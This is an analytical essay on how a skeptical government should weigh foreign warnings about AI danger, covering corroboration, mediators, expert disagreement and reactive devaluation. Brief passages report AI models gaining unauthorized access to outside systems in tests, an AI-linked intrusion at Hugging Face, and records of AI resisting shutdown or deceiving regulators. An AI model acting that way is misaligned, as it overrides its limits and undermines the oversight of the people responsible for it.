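For ozone, belief and interest both changed between 1985 and 1987. European policy moved soon after the Antarctic measurements, which should have made little difference if the Europeans had always believed the warning and had only been protecting their industries. But Britain remained among the most reluctant governments until after the protocol, although its own scientists had discovered the ozone hole. West Germany, which had a stronger environmental movement, was more willing to accept deep cuts. Both governments had the same evidence, so something else must explain the difference, and commercial interest is a likely candidate.

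These cases are also a limited guide. They are famous because their consequences were large, and a restriction that rivals quietly copied or ignored would have left less evidence. The United States was the sender each time, and many of the records of what its rivals thought come from American officials. The outcomes cannot show what would have happened if the United States had issued its warnings without restricting itself. Perhaps France would have sold more reprocessing plants, or Europe would have waited longer to act on CFCs.

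In each case, the United States gave up something it could largely do without. Halting its most advanced AI work would be a far greater sacrifice for a leading power that saw no danger, so these cases do not show how much a skeptical state should infer from such a halt.

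## Confirmation by third parties

A state that cannot test a warning itself can check whether others have reached the same conclusion. *Corroboration*, meaning confirmation by a party other than the sender, can add up to strong evidence even if each confirmation is weak. Suppose three organizations announce that the danger is real, and each announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they work independently, the ratios multiply to 27 and raise a 10% prior to 75%. But if two of them are repeating the third, the combined ratio is still 3 and the posterior is 25%.

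A receiver can rarely be sure whether the organizations share a source. Suppose each warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. If there is no danger, three independent organizations all warn with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, while three with a common source all warn with probability 0.2. A unanimous false alarm is therefore 25 times as likely if they share a source, so even a slight suspicion of sharing makes their unanimous warnings much weaker evidence of danger.

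| Probability that all three share one source | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 75% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 51% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 30% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% |

In 2003 Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four informants had described Iraq's mobile biological laboratories. Nearly all the intelligence came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American military intelligence had already labeled another of the four a fabricator.

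### Looking for a common source

For this purpose, two assessors are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. Separate offices and legal status don't guarantee this.

Shared data is the easiest link between sources to find, because the receiver can trace each claim back to the original observation. If three reports on an incident all rely on transcripts from one company, their agreement can support their reading of the transcripts but can't show that the transcripts are complete.

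A common funder matters to the extent that it chooses whom to support by what they are likely to conclude. If a foundation supports only people who already fear AI, the organizations it funds will warn of danger whether or not the danger exists. Shared dependence on access tends to have the opposite effect. If a company can shut out evaluators who embarrass it, they all have a reason to go easy on it, so their joint reassurance is weak evidence and a joint warning is stronger.

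Shared training is harder to detect, because people who learned the same methods can make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other. Editors of ancient texts work out which manuscripts descend from a common copy by looking for shared errors, since two scribes can easily both copy a passage correctly but rarely make the same unusual mistake. A receiver can likewise compare assessors' past mistakes. If two evaluators overlooked the same flaw in a test, their next agreement should count for little more than one opinion.

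### Witnesses who may be unreliable

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), worked out what a receiver should believe when it doubts the witnesses themselves. In their model, a reliable witness reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Let ρ be the probability that a witness is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable one reports danger. The likelihood ratio of one report of danger is

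(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) / ((1 − ρ)a).

If ρ and a are both 0.5, this is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The receiver also revises its opinion of the witnesses as the reports come in.

| Independent reports of danger | Probability of danger | Probability that any one of these witnesses is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| One | 25% | 17% |
| Two | 50% | 33% |
| Three | 75% | 50% |

A first report of danger mostly lowers a skeptic's trust in the witness, because the skeptic finds it easier to believe that the witness is unreliable than that the danger is real. Further reports restore that trust, since unreliable witnesses would agree only by chance. A government that dismisses each warning as it arrives because the source looks unreliable will never notice this effect, so it has to judge the reports together.

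Agreement on details is stronger evidence than agreement on generalities. An unreliable witness could easily say that AI is dangerous but would rarely happen to name a particular failure in a particular system. If a is 0.05, a single report of that failure has a ratio of 21. Two laboratories that independently describe the same unexpected behavior corroborate each other far better than two that only express alarm.

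Receivers usually prefer confirmation by different methods. With these numbers, three positive results from one test that is either sound or worthless have a combined likelihood ratio of only 9, compared with 27 for three separate tests. But Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions. Suppose a test has only a 20% chance of being sound, and a worthless test reports danger 10% of the time. Two positives from different tests then have a ratio of about 12, while two from the same test have a ratio of 26. A worthless test would rarely report danger twice, so a second positive from the same test is evidence that the test is sound. This holds only if a worthless test gives random answers. If it has a built-in tendency to find danger, it will report danger every time, and repeating it adds nothing.

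### Mediators who share the receiver's interests

Most third parties have motives, unlike the unreliable witnesses in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Asking a neutral party may not solve this, because Kydd (2003) showed in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality can make a mediator less believable.

In Kydd's model, a mediator has some information about whether one side will fight and advises the other side, which must decide how much to concede. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will always say that the opponent is ready to fight, because a frightened listener concedes more, which makes war less likely. The listener knows this and ignores the advice. A mediator who favors the listener dislikes needless concessions, so they would say if the opponent were likely to back down. The listener can therefore believe this mediator's advice to concede.

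Kydd contrasts two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to convince Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to say the same thing even if it were false. In 1999 Russian envoys told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, but he acknowledges a rival account in which Russia was no longer on Milosevic's side and the threat of invasion mattered little.

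The same argument applies to warnings about technology. Suppose an international agency learns whether the chance of an AI disaster is 5% or 50%. The agency would lose 10 in a disaster, and restraint by the receiver would prevent one. If the agency loses nothing from that restraint, it will warn in both cases, because restraint prevents an expected loss of either 0.5 or 5. If it loses 2 from restraint, it will warn only when the chance is 50%, and if it loses 8, it will never warn. Kydd likewise found that a mediator can be too biased to be honest.

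For Beijing, the most credible foreign confirmation would therefore come from a party that wants Chinese AI to succeed. But such a party may know less. Kydd notes that a mediator close to one side may have little new to tell that side about the other. A company that depends on Chinese models, for example, wants them to succeed but may never have had access to an American laboratory.

### Two experts with something to gain

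A receiver that cannot find an aligned expert may be able to use two biased ones. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Crawford and Sobel's game to two experts who both know the exact danger and speak in turn, each knowing that the other is advising.

If both experts lean the same way, the receiver gains nothing from the more biased one. With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the receiver's average squared error is 0.0083 when it consults only the less biased expert and 0.0247 in the best equilibrium where both experts' messages matter. The first expert can exaggerate slightly, confident that the second will go along.

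Two experts with opposite biases can deter each other from misreporting. The alarm-prone sender in the earlier example, with a bias of 0.1, could convey only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Suppose an expert who prefers too little restraint speaks first. If this expert understates the danger, the sender can object and obtain more restraint than the truth would have produced. If the expert tells the truth, the sender gains nothing by objecting, because the receiver responds only to claims at least 0.2 higher, and that much extra restraint is more than even the sender wants. The receiver then learns the exact danger whenever it is below 0.8, and the receiver's average squared error falls from 0.031 to less than 0.001.

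This fails if both experts are extremists, with biases of 1/2 or more. For example, a debate between a campaigner who would halt AI at any level of danger and an investor who would never slow it would inform nobody.

Krishna and Morgan's result for experts with similar leanings is also compatible with the rule that independent confirmations multiply, because their experts all know exactly the same thing. Two alarm-prone laboratories can still add to what the receiver knows if they have tested different systems.

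### International bodies as second opinions

Governments often seek a second opinion from an international organization. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) argues that powerful states take plans for using force to the UN Security Council, even when they don't need its help to win, because its approval informs two audiences. Foreign leaders want to know whether the state's aims are limited, and the state shows that they are by accepting delay, scrutiny and less freedom of action. Foreign publics want to know whether the policy is sensible, and they rely on the Council's approval instead of assessing the policy themselves.

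Approval by the UN Security Council is informative because its members disagree about so much. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Approval by a coalition of like-minded states is much less informative, because its members would have approved anyway. In a January 2003 poll, two thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

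Thompson's main case is the Gulf War. The United States obtained several Security Council resolutions before it attacked Iraq in 1991, and almost forty countries contributed personnel. But Iraq had openly seized Kuwait, so many governments might have supported the war without the Council. A government may also vote to endorse a claim it doubts because it fears losing aid. Yemen lost most of its American aid after it voted against authorizing force.

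*Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) tested how third-party endorsement affected the American public's support for a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. Endorsement raised support among people who valued the endorsing body. *Social Cues* (Chu, 2025) found that joint backing from the UN and NATO raised approval by about 24 to 27 percentage points, but its design could not separate the two organizations' effects.

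#### Endorsements nobody expected

The political scientist Terrence Chapman argued that an endorsement is most informative when it is surprising, as Matsumura and Tago (2019) explain in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*. Support from a state that usually objects can persuade the public, while its opposition tells them little. If the state is a friend of the proposing state, its refusal is more informative than its support.

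| | Sender's ally | Habitual objector |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses if the danger is real | 95% | 30% |
| Endorses if there is no danger | 60% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | 1.6 | 15 |
| Posterior from a 10% prior after an endorsement | 15% | 63% |
| Likelihood ratio of a refusal | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Posterior from a 10% prior after a refusal | 1% | 7% |

The objector's endorsement is valuable for the same reason as a warning from Calvert's complacent adviser, and it can lose its value in the same way. If the objector received a trade concession for its vote, the 2% might rise to 20%, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

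Matsumura and Tago ran online experiments in Japan on a hypothetical American intervention in the Middle East. They found that an unexpected British or French veto in the UN Security Council increased opposition. The veto also changed people's views of the intervention's legality and of American motives, but not their estimates of casualties or cost. An earlier Japanese experiment by Tago and Ikeda found that support was about the same after Chinese and Russian vetoes as after Council approval.

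Chu doubts that information explains such results. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, NATO's endorsement alone raised support for a humanitarian intervention by 26.4 points. Adding the Security Council's approval raised it by another 4.3, which was not statistically significant. NATO is the more like-minded body, so on Thompson's theory its approval should have mattered less. NATO also had the larger effect in Japan, while in Egypt only the Arab League's endorsement had a significant effect, of almost 6 points. Chu concludes that people follow the groups they identify with. In support of this view, telling Americans the operation's financial cost and the number of lives it would save hardly changed NATO's effect.

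Kydd's model would also predict some of this pattern, since a group that shares a person's interests is a more credible adviser. The experiments measured support for a war, not belief in a factual claim. Officials in Beijing may well give more weight to a body they regard as their own, but they should ask whether it has evidence that others lack.

### Who assesses AI

In late 2026, a skeptical state could get a second opinion on AI from four kinds of source. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a review of published research that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for their governments.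 METR and similar private evaluators investigate systems and incidents.

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who grants access | Chinese and Global South scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; about thirty countries and several international bodies nominate advisers | Mainly Britain | Nobody, since it reviews published work | Yes, including advisers from China, India and Kenya |
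| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The UN and voluntary donors | Nobody, since it has no right to inspect company systems | Yes, with at most two members of any nationality |
| British and American institutes | Their own governments | Taxpayers | AI companies, mostly by voluntary agreement | No formal role for China; Kenya belongs to the institutes' international network |
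| METR | Its own board | Mostly private donors | AI companies, case by case | No formal role |

The organizations with the broadest membership have the least access to AI systems, and those with the most access have no Chinese members. The Chinese or Brazilian government can therefore get either a broadly representative group's assessment of published evidence or a close examination of the systems by people it had no part in choosing.

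These opinions also overlap. The International AI Safety Report draws on results from the institutes and METR, which depend on what the companies let them see. Bengio also sits on the UN panel. If all four warned of the same danger, a receiver that multiplied their likelihood ratios would count some of the companies' evidence several times.

The UN panel comes closest to the diverse body in Thompson's theory. The United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing its members. That opposition should reassure governments that suspect AI safety of being an American project, because Washington evidently did not see the panel as its tool. However, the panel's breadth could make it slow to agree on anything specific, and a vague statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 even if it is unanimous.

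A skeptical state can more easily dismiss the private evaluators as a like-minded group. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion came from METR and Redwood Research, both based in Berkeley, California, and focused on the risk of losing control of AI. Their shared outlook matters little when they count messages in a transcript, because another analyst could repeat the count, but it matters more when they judge how dangerous the behavior would be in a stronger system.

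### What a split among experts does to the estimate

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

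A receiver could make a serious mistake by counting each expert's opinion as independent evidence. Suppose each expert expresses concern with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not, and 57 out of 100 are concerned. If their judgments were independent, the margin of 14 would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁴, or about 290, and would raise a 10% prior to 97%, which is far too confident a conclusion to draw from a narrow majority. If the experts instead fall into two clusters, each with its own shared assumptions, the receiver has something closer to two independent opinions. A warning with a ratio of 3 and a reassurance with a ratio of 1/3 cancel out, so the receiver stays at 10%.

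The split does matter to a receiver whose low prior came from thinking that experts dismiss the danger. That receiver should reconsider its prior.

The receiver could also ask which cluster knows more. In Field's survey, the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. It is the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. The least concerned may be unworried because they don't know these ideas. But people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to study it, so their lack of concern may instead explain why they are unfamiliar with the research.

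The sample only weakly supports either view. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and 9% of the respondents were safety researchers. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, with which Field was also affiliated, so their near-unanimous concern counts as little more than one opinion.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports probabilities collected from 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, the average was 21.5%. Either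 a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, so the threshold was lower than the word suggests.

Revising answers this way removes misunderstandings and lets experts correct one another, but it also makes their final answers less independent, so a receiver should not treat the result as 272 separate confirmations.

The 21.5% figure is a posterior, not a likelihood ratio, so its weight as evidence depends on the experts' prior. If they had started at 10%, their evidence would have had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, but if they had started at 20%, the ratio would have been only 1.1, and a receiver that starts at 10% should move to 11%. The average can also hide disagreement, because it would be about the same whether everyone answered 20% or a fifth answered 90% and the rest almost zero. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize belief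 and are not calibrated frequencies.

Their funding is less of a concern. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis. A bank has some interest in AI risk, but no obvious reason to want China to slow down. The listed contributors include staff of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, so the panel was not purely Western.

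### The receiver's own scientists

A government's own scientists are often best placed to confirm a foreign warning. They usually want their country to succeed, so they have the leaning that Kydd's model requires, and the government knows their past work. They can also explain the evidence to officials who would not know what to ask a foreigner. India's methane measurements and the British discovery of the ozone hole carried weight at home partly for these reasons.

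Domestic scientists may still rely on the same source as the foreign sender. In 1983 American scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". Vladimir Aleksandrov and his colleagues in Moscow ran their own simulations and agreed, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said the work of American and Soviet scientists had been a stimulus to act. But Aleksandrov had spent time at an American climate research center and had adapted an American computer model, so a flaw in that model could have misled both countries.

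Some Chinese scientists could play this role. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on matters such as transparency to users, which is very different from the risk of AI escaping human control. Scientists from both countries went further at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they agreed on a statement whose red lines included AI systems copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. Because the participants wrote the statement together, a receiver should count it as one confirmation, though the Chinese signatures make it a more surprising one.

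The objection is that scientists may say what their government wants to hear. Xiao (2026), of a research center at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers have increasingly limited opportunities to meet. Xiao argues that experts need places to disagree without fear of political or regulatory consequences, and without worrying that taking part will make it harder to travel later.

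Such pressure can make a warning stronger or weaker evidence, depending on its direction. Suppose that scientists who are free to speak would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. Their warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and their silence a ratio of 0.5. If officials discourage alarm, the probabilities might fall to 0.2 and 0.02. A warning would then have a ratio of 10, because few would take the risk without strong evidence, while silence would have a ratio of 0.8 and provide almost no evidence. Official encouragement has the opposite effect. In July 2026, as Xiao reports, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. The receiver learns little when a Chinese scientist repeats that phrase, but a great deal when one says that a particular Chinese system has resisted control.

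A government can reduce the pressure on its own advisers more easily than a foreign observer can correct for that pressure. It can ask several laboratories for separate, confidential estimates before their scientists meet one another or their foreign colleagues. The estimates will still reflect the scientists' common training, but they will be less likely to echo the minister or the most senior person in the room.

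## How people and governments misread signals

The calculations in the preceding sections assume a receiver that estimates likelihood ratios honestly, but real receivers often don't. Cai and Wang's subjects put too much faith in messages from strangers who wanted to mislead them, but a state facing an adversary is probably more likely to believe too little.

### The same plan from Reagan and from Gorbachev

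In 1986 researchers asked American pedestrians about a nuclear disarmament plan that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed. Both superpowers would immediately halve their long-range weapons, then keep cutting until almost none were left. The interviewers told some people that the plan was Gorbachev's, others that it was President Reagan's, and others that it came from a group of unnamed analysts.

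| Supposed author | Respondents who thought the plan even-handed or favorable to the United States |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), the psychologist Lee Ross discusses reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an adversary has made it.

Some devaluation is reasonable, because whoever drafts a proposal chooses terms that suit them. These percentages describe different groups of people, but suppose they were one person's confidence that the plan would not harm the United States. If learning that the plan was Gorbachev's lowered that confidence from 80% to 44%, the implied likelihood ratio would be about 0.2. The person would have to think Gorbachev about five times as likely to offer this plan if it harmed the United States as if it did not.

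In 1986, an American could have been suspicious of Soviet arms proposals, and Soviet officials had grounds for similar suspicion of American ones. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations spoke of strategic stability in arms control while reshaping the nuclear balance in America's favor. A Soviet negotiator would often have been right to discount American proposals because of their source.

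Three studies by Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, show how far this suspicion can mislead people. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by their own government lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. People can also devalue a proposal from political opponents within their own country. Jewish hawks thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not.

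The third study explored whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote them. For example, a "pause" in AI development might sound like a halt for everyone if a friend proposes it, but like a halt for those who are behind if a rival does. A receiver can reduce this problem by asking the sender to define the terms before judging them.

An opponent's reaction can also change how people see an offer from their own side. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (2006), Ifat Maoz gave Israeli Jews a news report about an Israeli concession. They rated the concession more highly when told that the Palestinians had rejected it than when told that they had accepted it. Acceptance suggests that the other side benefits, which is bad news only if one side's gain is the other's loss. If American officials reason the same way, Beijing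 could make a joint limit on AI less popular in Washington by agreeing to it.

All these experiments concern proposals, so they apply most directly to the remedy a sender recommends. They don't show that people devalue factual claims to the same degree, but a receiver that dislikes the remedy may still discount the evidence of danger as a result.

### Costs that the receiver does not see

A costly signal informs the receiver only if the receiver recognizes the cost. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) point out that the cost depends partly on the receiver's perception, though theorists usually treat it as a property of the signal. They ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who changed their minds most readily were those who had needed the least reassurance about Iran, so costly signals widened the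 disagreement among Americans.

This can happen even if everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose two receivers start at 10% and see the same self-imposed restriction on AI. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that an unworried sender would have done the same, so on the earlier assumptions it moves to 35%. The second puts that chance at 90% and moves only to 11%. Their difference is reasonable if each has independent grounds for its estimate. But if the second decides that the restriction must have been a minor sacrifice because a rival accepted it, it is using its distrust of the rival to dismiss evidence that should test that distrust.

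Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, compared what signalers expected with how receivers behaved in three controlled experiments. He randomly gave some signalers high resolve, meaning a stronger reason to stand firm. These signalers were more likely to sink costs, so the costs carried information. But receivers did not give way as the signalers expected.

A receiver may recognize the signaler's resolve and still decide not to give way. That may be why a high sunk cost did make threats more credible in later experiments by Quek, where people only had to rate a threat described to them.

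A sender can misread the receiver too. Suppose an American laboratory cancels an expensive model and its Chinese competitors carry on. Washington might conclude that Beijing doesn't care about the danger, when Beijing may not have known what the cancellation cost. The laboratory could help by publishing what it gave up, in a form that outsiders can check.

People seem to understand tied hands better. For *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), Takei, Moon and Imada asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to imagine that another country objected to an American military base. In some versions that country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others the leader made no threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Before they learned the outcome, a threat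 also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 points if it was a dictatorship. That difference was not statistically significant.

If this extends to promises, American audiences might think a public commitment would bind Xi Jinping as much as it would an elected leader. But leaders may not think about each other's domestic politics at all. Takei and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that Nikita Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, although President Kennedy had committed himself on television.

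Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament. They found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how leaders and the public judged a country's resolve. The leaders differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

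The finding on sunk costs seems to conflict with Quek's 2016 result, but the signals may not have been comparable. Quek notes that real signals are seldom pure sunk costs. Mobilizing troops, the usual example, also improves a country's chances of winning and exposes its leader to criticism if he or she later backs down. A politician who finds mobilization convincing may be responding to those effects rather than to the expense.

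### When a warning lowers belief

Two receivers who trust the sender to different degrees can reasonably update their beliefs in opposite directions after the same warning. This requires a sender worse than the opportunist, who warns equally often whether or not the danger is real. This worse sender, a *deceiver*, hides real dangers, perhaps so that a rival will run into them, and invents false ones to keep the rival away from a useful technology.

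Suppose a deceiver warns with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. An honest sender, as before, warns with probability 0.9 and 0.1. If q is the probability that the sender is honest and the only alternative is a deceiver, the likelihood ratio of a warning is

(0.2 + 0.7q) / (0.8 − 0.7q).

| | Trusting receiver (q = 0.8) | Distrustful receiver (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 3.2 | 0.5 |
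| Probability of danger after a warning, from 10% | 26% | 5% |
| Probability of danger after silence, from 10% | 3% | 18% |
| Probability that the sender is honest after a warning | 49% | 6% |

The ratio falls below 1 when q is less than about 0.43. The distrustful receiver then takes the warning as a sign that the sender wants to keep a safe technology for itself. The warning also makes both receivers less confident that the sender is honest, because both initially thought the danger unlikely.

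By the same reasoning, if an American warning about AI reassures a distrustful receiver, American silence should alarm it, because its possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its prior. A government that feels safer whether Americans warn about AI or say nothing is no longer learning from them.

John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, came close to this error. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles suggested that the Soviets needed the workers elsewhere and said he would rather have the men doing guard duty than making atomic bombs. In a 1962 study of Dulles's public statements, the political scientist Ole Holsti found that Dulles tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behavior to Soviet weakness, and that his general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed.

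Dulles may have been right about the troop cut, since Soviet leaders did have economic reasons for it. But if he took friendly acts as signs of weakness and hostile ones as proof of hostility, no Soviet action could have changed his mind.

### The receiver's interest in disbelief

A receiver also has something at stake, because accepting that advanced AI is dangerous may mean giving up a technology it wants. In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) concluded that people remain closed to an argument if accepting it would expose them to intolerable uncertainty, threat or humiliation. They drew on their work with people on both sides of the conflicts in Northern Ireland and between Israelis and Palestinians.

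The receiver should therefore discount its own side's skepticism just as it discounts the sender's alarm. Suppose a warning has raised a leader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 36%, and she asks for a review. Neutral reviewers would dismiss the warning in 20% of cases where the danger is real and in 80% of cases where it is not. The ministry responsible for developing AI would dismiss it in 70% of cases where the danger is real and in 95% of cases where it is not.

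| Result of the review | Neutral reviewers | AI ministry |
|---|---|---|
| They dismiss the warning | 12% | 29% |
| They accept the warning | 69% | 77% |

If the ministry rejects the warning, a leader who treats the ministry as neutral will lower her estimate to 12%, when she should lower it only to 29%. If the ministry accepts the warning, that is stronger evidence than acceptance by a neutral panel, just as a warning from Calvert's complacent adviser would be. The leader should still examine the ministry's objections, which may be right regardless of its interest.

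Bland and Ross also write that each side in a conflict tends to think it sees matters objectively while self-interest distorts the other side's view. Each side then expects neutral parties to agree with it and takes their disagreement as evidence of hostile bias. This can make corroboration fail. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, further independent reports restore the receiver's trust, but a receiver that attributes every unwelcome report to bias never regains that trust.

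Bland and Ross add that the weaker side often responds coolly to a unilateral concession by the stronger one, even when the concession would benefit it, because it already feels humiliated by its weakness. A leading state that restrains its own AI work may get the same response. Bland and Ross advise each side to describe a future that the other would find bearable, as Nelson Mandela did when he spoke about the place of white people in a democratic South Africa. An American warning might therefore be better received if it explained what AI China could still build. This advice comes from experience, not controlled tests. Following it might make China more willing to listen, but it would not give China evidence that the danger is real.

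### Checks a government can apply

A government can ask whether the same evidence from a neutral source would persuade it. For example, an American company might publish records of an AI system resisting shutdown. If the government would find the same records convincing from a Swiss university, it should say what it suspects the company of doing to them, such as forging them or publishing them selectively. It can investigate either suspicion. If it can't name one, it is probably reacting to the company's nationality.

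The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar exercise in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students with strong opinions on capital punishment read two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Without instructions, they judged the study that agreed with them to be better, and their views became more extreme. Asking them to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The students imagined a different result rather than a different source, so the experiment supports the check only indirectly.

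A government can write down beforehand what would change its view, for example that it will raise its estimate from 10% to at least 30% if two of its own laboratories reproduce a specified behavior. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) supports this approach with an experiment on hiring a police chief. Participants tended to decide that whatever qualifications the male candidate had were the important ones. When they had to commit to criteria before learning the candidates' sex, they no longer favored the man. A government that wants to stay skeptical can still defeat this check by setting a standard that no evidence could meet, so someone outside the responsible ministry should review the standard.

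The government can also have *separate teams judge the source and the content*. NATO countries grade intelligence reports twice, from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. But research for the US Army in the 1960s found that people usually gave matching grades for the two. Separate teams should make this less likely, if the team judging the content does not know the source.

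Experts are vulnerable to this kind of influence too. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had previously judged to match. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their judgment. The sample is tiny, and although the experiment shows why separation might help, it didn't test whether it does.

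The teams' answers still have to be combined. Suppose the content team concludes that a positive test would occur 50% of the time if the danger is real and 5% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 10. The source team estimates the probability s that the sender would have produced a positive result regardless. The combined ratio is

(0.5(1 − s) + s) / (0.05(1 − s) + s).

A 10% prior rises to 37% if s is 5% (a ratio of 5.4), but only to 15% if s is 40% (a ratio of 1.6). This shows a leader that the disagreement is about fabrication or selection, and that access to the original records might settle it. The method doesn't help with a bare statement, because there is nothing in it for the content team to examine.

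### From survey respondents to foreign ministries

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, but politicians may not respond very differently. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups. Takei and colleagues also cite research in which findings about resolve from a sample of the American public largely held for members of the Knesset. They add that experiments on elites often have too few participants to detect small effects.

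This evidence is about individuals, but governments decide through organizations. A ministry can consult specialists and old files, which should correct some errors, but junior officials may write what they think the minister wants to read. Israeli legislators are also an imperfect guide to Chinese officials, who answer to different superiors and face different penalties for being wrong. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that governments have these biases than evidence of how large the biases are.

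The evidence for the checks is weaker still, since none of the three experiments involved officials judging a rival's warning. A ministry could test itself by giving two groups of analysts the same technical report on an AI danger, attributed to an American company for the first group and to a domestic laboratory for the second. If the first group found more fault with the statistics, the difference would measure the ministry's own reactive devaluation.

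## The AI warnings of September to December 2026

When Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, a skeptical government already had much to weigh from the American laboratories. Besides the July attack on Hugging Face, Chen lists two disclosures from early September. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached what the company calls the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, and Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. In his essay, Amodei interpreted such events and made a request.

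### Two weeks in September

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access of an employee so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, but the other two would restrain it only if others joined in.

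Amodei also said that he had changed his mind. A slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had warned about AI for years without asking the industry to slow down, so this change makes the essay somewhat better evidence than another general warning.

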